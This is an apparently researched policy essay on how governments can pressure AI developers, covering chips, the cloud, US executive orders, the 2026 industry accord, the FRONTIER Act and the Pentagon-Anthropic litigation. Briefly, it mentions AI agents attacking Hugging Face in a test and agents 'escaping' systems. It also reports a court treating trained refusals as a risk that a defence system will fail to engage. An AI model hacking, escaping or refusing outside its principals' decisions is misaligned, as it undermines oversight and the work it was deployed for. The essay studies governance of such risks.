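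Chips are the easiest input to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons. Large clusters are hard to hide because they fill data centres and use a lot of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips, whereas anyone who has an algorithm can copy it. Officials can measure computing power. A few companies dominate key stages of production, including designing chips and making the lithography machines that print the circuits. These features let a government see who is training large models, influence who gets to train them, and cut off companies that break the rules.

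The leverage a government gets from restricting chips weakens over time. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, better algorithms alone halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a chip limit that just barely blocks a capability today would have to be eight times tighter in two years to keep blocking it. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says that the grey market in chips is growing faster than the system meant to contain it. Barnett and Scher point out that countries could eventually make their own chips.

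A cloud company can cut off a customer immediately, while export controls generally can't disable chips that a customer already has. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud companies help governments by protecting intellectual property, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and acting against those who break the rules. Electricity is a slower form of leverage. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips needs roughly 130 to 180 megawatts, so a developer usually needs permits and a large grid connection. A government that refused them would delay the developer's future models, but not the one it is about to release.

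A government that provides 2% of a developer's sales can't threaten much by cancelling its own contracts, but it can threaten more if its contractors also have to stop using the developer's products. In the United States, the government can bar a company from defence work by designating it a supply-chain risk, which is a finding that a supplier endangers national security systems.

Developers also depend on investors, who may react to a threat before the government carries it out. *Sovereign by necessity?* calls the leading laboratories commercially fragile because their borrowing far exceeds their earnings. An official could therefore do a lot of damage by announcing an investigation just before a share sale, even if the investigation finds nothing.

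Pressure on individuals is the hardest kind to see. Officials can investigate an executive, withhold a security clearance or threaten a foreign researcher's visa. In China they can also use what The Cairo Review calls party-state channels. A company that gives in to this pressure may describe its decision as voluntary.

### What holds a government back

Courts can overturn an order, but often too late to matter. If a judge takes two months to rule on an order imposing a 30-day delay, the ruling affects only the government's next such order. A judge can suspend an order within days, but a developer that needs the same government's contracts or permits may decide not to sue.

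The duty to pay compensation limits takeovers much more than it limits lesser forms of control. The US Constitution requires fair payment when the government takes private property for public use. At the valuation implied by the proposed 5% stake, buying all of OpenAI would cost about $852 billion. A court would be unlikely to treat a 30-day delay as a taking.

A legislature can refuse to fund an agency, set the procedure it must follow, or take away its powers. A free press makes it riskier for officials to pressure a company in private. When the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models in June 2026, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* told customers the same day that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Under a government that controlled the press, the company might have had to give its customers a different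 explanation.

Developers can also threaten to leave, though a headquarters is easier to move than a data centre. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that constraints such as electricity, cooling and latency (the delay as data travels) prevent companies from moving computing power freely. Researchers can leave more easily, taking their knowledge with them.

A government loses most of its leverage over a model once the developer publishes the weights. It can still forbid domestic companies to use or host the model, and reports in July 2026 suggested that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. However, criminals with copies could ignore such a ban. A government can also benefit from published weights because it can run the model itself. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that the government then no longer depends on the developer's policies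 or finances.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

In *The autonomous power of the state*, the sociologist Michael Mann (1984) distinguished two ways a state can be strong. Despotic power is the range of things rulers can do without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's ability to reach into society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory.

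Mann's example is the Red Queen from *Alice*, who can order anyone's head cut off. In an ancient empire she would have had great despotic power, but people out of her sight would have been fairly safe. A modern democracy is nearly the opposite, because its tax office knows almost everyone's income but its leaders can't simply seize an opponent's house.

Mann used the two kinds of power to sort states into four types. Medieval European kingdoms had little of either. Ancient empires had a lot of despotic power but limited reach. Modern capitalist democracies have great reach but little despotic power, while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union came close to having a lot of both. Mann thought those two regimes had probably traded some reach for despotic power, because neither mobilised its society as fully as Britain did in the Second World War.

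A government with despotic power can stop an AI model immediately, but it needs infrastructural power to know which model to stop and to check that the developer has obeyed. Most safety work, including testing models, finding undeclared training runs and inspecting security, also depends on infrastructural power.

A government's reach can also make abuse easier. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) warns that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime. For example, a president could use a chip registry built to find dangerous training runs to identify data centres to seize. The paper adds that infrastructural power is reciprocal. A government that relies on a few cloud companies to enforce its rules, for instance, gives those companies some leverage over it.

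### Why an unpredictable government may learn less

A ruler who can break any promise has trouble getting people to rely on his promises. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) makes this argument about royal borrowing in England, where lenders had little reason to lend willingly to a king who could rewrite the terms. In 1604–05 the Crown demanded loans of £111,891, nominally for one year, and it still owed £20,363 in December 1609.

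After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, the Crown could not change its agreements without the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years. England was at war for most of that time, so the government wanted money, but lenders also had to be willing to supply it. North and Weingast's explanation is that the new limits on the state's power led lenders to expect repayment.

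A good reputation can also make a ruler's promises believable, but North and Weingast argue that this tends to fail in a crisis. A king who may lose his throne this year cares less about being able to borrow in ten years. A government that thinks it is losing a race for advanced AI may feel similar pressure to break its promises to developers.

AI regulators need information from developers, somewhat as kings needed money from lenders. Suppose a published rule requires any developer that reports a serious flaw to delay its model for 30 days, at a cost of $100 million. If the developer hides the flaw, there is a 10% chance that the government finds out and imposes costs of $3 billion. Hiding it has an expected cost of $300 million, so the developer reports it.

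Now suppose the government responds unpredictably to a reported flaw, with an 80% chance of imposing the 30-day delay and a 20% chance of banning the model, which would cost the developer $2 billion. The expected cost of reporting rises to $480 million, and hiding the flaw becomes cheaper than reporting it. To make reporting worthwhile again, the government would need more than a 16% chance of discovering hidden flaws. It could also publish the conditions for a ban and have an independent body make sure it follows them. It shouldn't rule out bans for reported flaws, because some flaws justify a ban.

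The June order made this problem more pressing. The R Street Institute asks whether the government can now shut down a model whenever someone reports a vulnerability. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* suggests that officials could use safety measures as political leverage over the industry. Rational Standard's *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* predicts that developers will respond by working in private and publishing less.

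That prediction is plausible, but there is little evidence for it yet. Anthropic, the company affected by the order, disclosed less than seven weeks later that its models had breached three organisations. But outsiders can't count the problems that companies hide, so a few public disclosures don't show whether the prediction is right.

A government can be predictable and still face few limits on its power. The trade publication Compliance Week notes that China published its system for controlling AI releases in 2023, while the US government put its own together within a month in 2026. A Chinese developer may therefore find routine decisions easier to predict than an American developer does, but it has less protection if the Chinese government decides to change the rules.

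### Host, supplier and market

The government of the country where a developer is based has the most direct leverage. It can question the staff, search the offices and stop a model before anyone outside the company uses it. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the government can cut off users everywhere with one order.

International law recognises a government's claim to regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. The second claim gives the US government some authority over foreign data centres run by American companies. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the total investment. Chinese companies operated 8%, which accounted for 5% of the investment.

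These estimates are rough because Richardson and colleagues used investment as a stand-in for computing power, stopped collecting data in 2024, and found no named operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Information about China was especially scarce. But a country that builds a data centre to gain independence may still be exposed to American orders if it hires an American company to run it.

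A supplier country can refuse to provide chips or cloud computing, but it can't directly command a foreign developer. It can also offer access in return for concessions. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its cooperation with China as part of its technology partnership with the United States.

Threatening to cut off supplies encourages customers to find alternatives. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and after that it could still deny access in a crisis. Europe built its own navigation system, Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies. *Sovereign by necessity?* predicts similar duplication in AI, because no assurance of access is fully credible. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says that European and Asian customers are already looking for other suppliers after the June order.

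A country that is only a market can threaten little more than what the developer earns there. If the country provides 10% of the developer's annual revenue, a 30-day delay there costs at most about 0.8% of annual revenue, and the developer will probably comply. If the country demands a change to the model worldwide that would cost 15% of annual revenue, the developer would lose less by leaving.

### Four questions about any government's power

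Comparing governments requires asking how fast the state can act, how far its decision reaches, who can contest it, and whether anyone can reverse it.

If government testers find that a model is unusually good at breaking into bank computers, officials may want to delay its release for 30 days while the banks repair their software. Their power to do so depends on where the developer is based and whether it has published the model's weights.

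| | Developer at home | Foreign developer selling locally | Foreign developer with published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours if an agency already has the power; otherwise as long as persuasion takes | Hours or days to block local sales, if the law allows it | Too late to delay release; perhaps days to order local hosts to remove the model |
| Reach | Users everywhere | Local customers | Local companies that obey the law |
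| Who can contest it | The developer, in domestic courts and the press if they are independent | The developer, in local courts; its home government, through diplomacy | Local hosts and users |
| Reversal | The government can lift the delay, but the developer has lost a month | The government can lift the delay, but the developer may have left | The government can lift its ban, but nobody can recall the weights |

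If the developer is domestic, the delay gives the banks a month before anyone can use the model against them. A delay imposed on a foreign developer could make the banks less safe, because criminals abroad could use the model immediately while local security teams would have to wait a month to use it to find holes in their own systems. The government would do better to ask the developer's home government for a worldwide delay, or the developer for early access for local banks.

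If the weights are already public, a ban on local use would hurt the banks' defenders and do almost nothing to stop attackers. Officials could achieve more by warning the banks that day.

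## The United States: voluntary agreements backed by emergency powers

No federal law requires an American company to get approval before it releases an AI model. The government mostly gets companies to cooperate by asking. But officials can also use older laws, written for other purposes, against a developer that defies or worries them, as they did with Anthropic in 2026. The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act against the company and designated it a supply-chain risk, and the Commerce Department used export controls to take two of its models offline.

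### From a reporting duty to voluntary tests

President Biden's 2023 order made developers report safety-test results but gave the government no power to stop a model. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His own order of June 2026 revived government testing but not the duty to report, so PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) is only partly right to present it as a return to the earlier policy. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled", according to Newsday.

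Testing had continued in the meantime at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. CAISI began under Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025.

CAISI gets access to a model only if the developer agrees. Under its agreements, testers look for national security risks in areas such as cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. The evaluations are unclassified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all work with the centre, as Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports. CAISI can warn a company that its model is dangerous, but it can't make the company fix the model or delay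 its release. Congress has never established the centre in law, so an administration that lost interest could shrink or close it.

### The June order

For a few weeks in May 2026, the administration considered a much stronger measure, which would have required some frontier models to get government clearance before release. Previews of Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears about how quickly AI could exploit holes in software. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, compared the clearance requirement to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs.

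According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House then drafted a voluntary scheme instead, invited AI executives to a signing in late May, and abruptly postponed it. The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model, while some people in the industry wanted 14. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows 30 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

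The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure with four steps:

1. Officials develop classified tests of how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses that line.
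3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The threshold depends only on cyber skills, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens wouldn't be covered. CAISI might still test such a model under a separate agreement.

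The order also states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or clearance. But another clause preserves every power that agencies already have by law, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them against Anthropic. The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court, so if officials kept a model for 45 days, for instance, the developer couldn't sue them for breaking the order.

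Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the scheme as voluntary in form but containing a substantial review structure. That seems fair, because once the NSA has a test and a threshold, a company that refuses to submit a powerful model will stand out, and officials may suspect it is hiding something.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's choice of customers

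Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, but they were influencing releases before then. By the end of June, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 and limited access to vetted partners after talks with the government, according to The Indian Express (2026). Sam Altman accepted that the model needed extensive safety testing but said he didn't like the idea of the government picking the customers.

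Altman's complaint suggests that officials had something closer to control than influence, at least over the choice of customers, because OpenAI complied with a request it disliked. No statute required OpenAI to limit the release, but the talks took place around the time Anthropic's models were offline, so the company knew what the Commerce Department could do.

Limiting a release can make people safer if the first customers are hospitals and banks that use the model to find and fix security flaws in their own software. It helps much less if officials choose customers for other reasons, and outsiders can't know the reasons when the conversation is private.

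### The accord of 29 September

Trump signed the one-page *White House Accord on Super Intelligence* with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and executives from AMD and Palantir came to the White House that day but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

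The accord first makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitments that follow.

| Clause | What each company promises | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models during training and use for dangerous capabilities and for alignment (whether they behave as intended), and to ensure they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which findings should stop a training run or a release |
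| Internal team | To empower staff who check that the controls work and that the company fixes any faults | How independent they are of the people building the model |
| Outside auditor | To work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended | Who qualifies, and which tests they run |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls and receive the reports of staff and auditors | Whether anyone outside the company sees those reports |
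| Shared standards | To meet the other signatories and establish standards and best practices | What happens if they disagree |
| Future law | To carry out these steps whether or not a law requires them, while accepting that it may make sense to write them into law over time | Which steps, and when |

The auditor's task is the weakest part. Auditors assess whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, so a company with poor controls could still pass. For example, if a company decides to test a model for biological risks once a year, an auditor who finds that the test took place on schedule can report that the control is working, even if the company releases a much more capable model every two months.

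Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and might gain from a rule that kept out less qualified competitors, but the question is still a good one when companies hire their own auditors.

The clause on shared standards carries an antitrust risk because the signatories compete with one another. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A president's signature doesn't exempt companies from antitrust law, though an act of Congress could. The companies may therefore avoid agreeing on the standards that would slow them most.

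Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in July and September 2023. The new accord adds a role for boards and outside auditors. Mark Zuckerberg called it a starting point for industry-wide standards.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the winter deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other named members are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

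The force is to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, then write a report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring cite reports that it has 120 days, which would put the deadline at 1 February 2027. These tasks give the force no power to test, delay or block a model. Its members have more power in their other jobs. For example, Ferguson's commission can demand documents from a company, and Michael's department can stop buying from one. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI and controls exports.

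Trump said the force would ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology. The officials who oversee the accord must therefore also keep American companies ahead, a conflict similar to the one that troubled the Atomic Energy Commission.

The accord had no dates for two months. On 3 December, members of the force met the signatories and they agreed on some dates, according to a Reuters report published by CNA (2026).

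| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

Oddly, a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs any standards for the auditor to check. The board committee's first compliance review is due by the same day as the standards, so the committee may be able to confirm little more than that the standards exist. The commitment to hold the committee meeting is also weak, because the White House says only that companies "will aim to" do so.

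The dates are still an improvement on a promise with no deadline, because anyone can check in January whether a company has named an auditor.

### What happens to a company that doesn't comply

The accord isn't legally enforceable, and Trump called it "morally binding". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it adds no regulatory requirements. A company that missed the January deadline would break no law and face no penalty under the accord.

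A developer that claimed to follow the accord and didn't could still get into trouble indirectly. American law forbids companies to deceive consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission has often used that rule against companies that broke their published privacy promises. The commission could try the same argument against the developer. To win, it would probably have to show that the company had misled customers about something they cared about, which would be hard when the promise is as vague as "robust internal controls".

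The Justice Department may also get involved. In November it announced an AI task force, separate from Clayton's, that will coordinate investigations and write guidance on how prosecutors should judge companies' compliance measures, according to The National Law Review. In his June order, Trump had already told prosecutors to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. If a developer's agents hacked a hospital, prosecutors might treat the developer more leniently for having the controls the accord describes. But it isn't clear that a developer whose agents escaped by accident has committed a crime.

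Officials could also use their leverage over contracts and exports, but the accord doesn't specify when. They could ignore a serious lapse by a company they liked and punish another company for a small one without contradicting the accord.

### The states

The binding rules come mostly from the states. California and New York require frontier developers to have a risk management framework and to report safety breaches to the state, according to The New Republic's *This Could Be the Biggest Issue of 2027*. Illinois also requires safety audits. In October California enacted laws that set up a process for validating AI auditors, which partly addresses Desai's question. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026), the day after the accord's first deadline.

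These state duties cover planning, reporting and auditing, and don't require a company to wait for permission. But a state can enforce them even if the White House objects, and the largest developers can hardly give up the Californian or New York market to escape them.

Trump has tried to remove state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. That December he signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Justice Department created a team for the lawsuits in January, but by the spring the Commerce Department hadn't finished the list of laws to target, The National Law Review reported.

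The states are likely to become more active. In November Democrats raised their number of governorships from 24 to 30 and took full control of six more states, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 30 September, the day after the accord, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed an industry-wide inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) reported that the inquiry had already been under way for weeks.

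The commission can compel companies to hand over records, which neither CAISI nor the Super Intelligence Force can do. This power could fill the gap left by the narrow brief OpenAI gave the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. But the commission has no power to approve models, and its cases often take years. Its chairman also sits on the president's task force, so a company under investigation will have to deal with him in both roles.

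### Congress after November

Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, enough to hold hearings and issue subpoenas. They are 31 House votes and 11 Senate votes short of overriding a veto, so any law Trump opposes would need a lot of Republican support.

The most important pending bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to BillTrack50's summary, the biggest companies would have to undergo regular assessments by licensed outside verifiers. A federal watchdog would report every year on whether those verifiers were independent of the industry.

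The bill would also give the government a standing emergency power, which it now lacks. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could issue a provisional order sooner, based on a preliminary finding. Because the power covers internal use, it could have applied to the test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

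The power applies only to "imminent" risks, which the bill's text (2026) defines as present or impending. A model that might become dangerous in a year, after users build better tools around it, would probably not qualify.

An earlier draft from June defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. It would have written CAISI into law with $300 million over three years and fined large developers up to $1 million a day for each violation. A year of fines for one violation would total at most $365 million. That would be ruinous for a company at the draft's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue, but a company with revenue of $40 billion would lose less than 1% of it and might accept the fines to stay ahead.

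The main dispute is over whether the July bill should stop states from adding their own rules on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, pointed out that the bill takes its ideas from the same state laws it would override. On 19 November Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't accepted the changes. She would gain support among Democrats but might lose Obernolte, the Republican whose backing helps most with a Republican president.

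Other bills go further. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to remain able to shut down their systems and let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act seems more likely to pass than either, but it too must start again when the new Congress meets in January. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) quoted his complaint that lawmaking in Congress "is a frustratingly slow process."

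### Speed, reach, appeal and reversal

The US government can act quickly when officials use a power they already have. The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline within a day. A request can also work in days if the company is willing, though the June order allows up to 30 days for testing. Creating new legal powers takes far longer, as the FRONTIER Act shows.

Most of the leading AI developers are American, so a US government restriction can affect users worldwide. But the accord is voluntary and places a moral obligation only on its six signatories, and the June order's tests cover only cyber skills.

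A company can challenge a formal order in court and complain in the press about an informal one, as Altman did, but it can't appeal a request. Outsiders have even less recourse. A hospital that thinks a model is too dangerous to release has no procedure for objecting, and it can't cite the NSA's tests because they are classified.

Most of these arrangements are easy to reverse, which helps when officials make a mistake. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Anthropic after 18 days. But safeguards are just as easy to remove. Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement on his first day back in office, and the next president could end the June order as quickly. The companies could also abandon the accord without anyone's permission.

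### What flexibility gains and what it costs

Flexible agreements suit AI because the technology changes faster than Congress can legislate. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations could soon miss dangerous models as better algorithms reduce the computation they need, whereas the NSA can revise its threshold without a vote. If developers agreed, officials who had tested only for hacking could start testing for a more serious danger within a week.

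Companies may also be more open with testers who can't punish them, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the June order. But the same government took Anthropic's models offline ten days later, so the United States may get less of this openness than its voluntary agreements suggest.

The case against the arrangement is that safety depends on what a few people want. Companies decide what their controls should achieve, hire the auditors and receive the reports, and the White House decides whether to take an interest. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a Trump-aligned political committee, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The donation doesn't show that anyone bought lenient treatment, but a company subject to a published standard and an independent regulator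 would have less to gain from giving one, and the public would have less reason to be suspicious.

The system also has very few options between a polite request and an emergency order. If a signatory hires a weak auditor and skips half its biological tests, officials can ask it to do better, or they can use export controls to stop customers around the world from using its model. The request may achieve nothing, and export controls are so drastic that officials may put them off until something has gone wrong. Ordinary regulators handle such cases with fines, deadlines and published warnings. The states have begun to introduce some of these tools, but the federal government still has none designed for frontier AI.

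## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on use

Early in 2026 the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic remove two safeguards that limited how the military could use its model Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep them, but the Pentagon would accept no limits beyond the law. The dispute does not fit the usual argument for state authority, which assumes that companies want to hurry and governments want them to be careful.

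### Two limits that existed on paper

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial terms, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

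Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms. It couldn't see what the Pentagon typed into Claude, so it might never have known if an officer had broken them. It also couldn't alter or shut down a model once it was running on military systems.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put a similar clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two.

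A military operation then added to the mistrust. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says press reports in the court record identify it as the January capture of Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a Pentagon software supplier, and he treated this as a sign that the company might interfere in future. Anthropic took no action to stop this use, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon the company did not object to it.

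### From the ultimatum to the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February.

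The designation happened in stages, which is why press accounts date it to both February and March. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency, on social media, to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. That day Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and said he thought they were "very close".

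### What the three laws can do

The Defense Production Act is the Pentagon's only tool that could force a company to supply something. An order for the existing Claude without the two contract limits would have been easier to defend than one that required Anthropic to build something new. But the regulations let a supplier turn down a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms. The Pentagon could have replied that Anthropic had already waived many of its regular terms for the military.

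An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would have been harder to justify. The regulations also let a supplier reject an order for something it doesn't supply, and a retrained Claude didn't exist. Anthropic would probably have argued that the First Amendment protects its choices about what its model says. The Pentagon never carried out the threat, so no court has ruled on either kind of order.

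The designation rested on two other laws. Section 3252, which dates from 2010, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. Its definition, quoted in National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

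| Law | Written to deal with | What it lets the Pentagon do | Can it make a company change a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act (1950) | Shortages of military supplies | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them first | Untested |
| Section 3252 (2010) | Sabotage of military systems by an adversary | Keep a supplier out of national security systems | No |
| Supply Chain Security Act (2018) | Sabotage or manipulation of technology the government buys | Keep a supplier out of its contracts and subcontracts | No |

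Neither supply-chain law lets the government order a company to change its model, but exclusion can make refusing very expensive. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Its Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, so the threatened loss was at least 20 times larger. Anthropic's estimate was based on the assumption that Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with the company would stand, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

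### Two lawsuits with different results

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It challenged the designation made under the 2018 law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because challenges under that law go directly there. It challenged everything else in California.

In California, Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March while the case continued. In August she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, and that the government should have given the company notice and a chance to respond first. She also ruled that Section 3252 didn't apply, because it was aimed at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly.

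The memo giving the government's reasons did not help its case. Michael wrote the four-page document after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Pentagon regulations required the undersecretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, did it himself. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press." He also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, a claim the government later dropped.

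The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. On 8 April it refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

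Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse tasks, even with "noble intentions". Because the company could enforce its contract terms through training, he found it reasonable to worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, and that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a security threat.

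The two courts were partly answering different questions. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't change a model the military was already using. The D.C. Circuit didn't need to disagree, because it was concerned with how the company trains its models. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which gives it a chance to find unwanted refusals, but the tests can miss a refusal that would matter in combat.

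The courts disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for criticising the government. That plausibly explains removing Claude from weapons systems, but it doesn't explain well why every federal agency, including the one that oversees housing finance, was told to stop using Claude. Lin's finding of retaliation fits those broader measures better.

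On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to grant the rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

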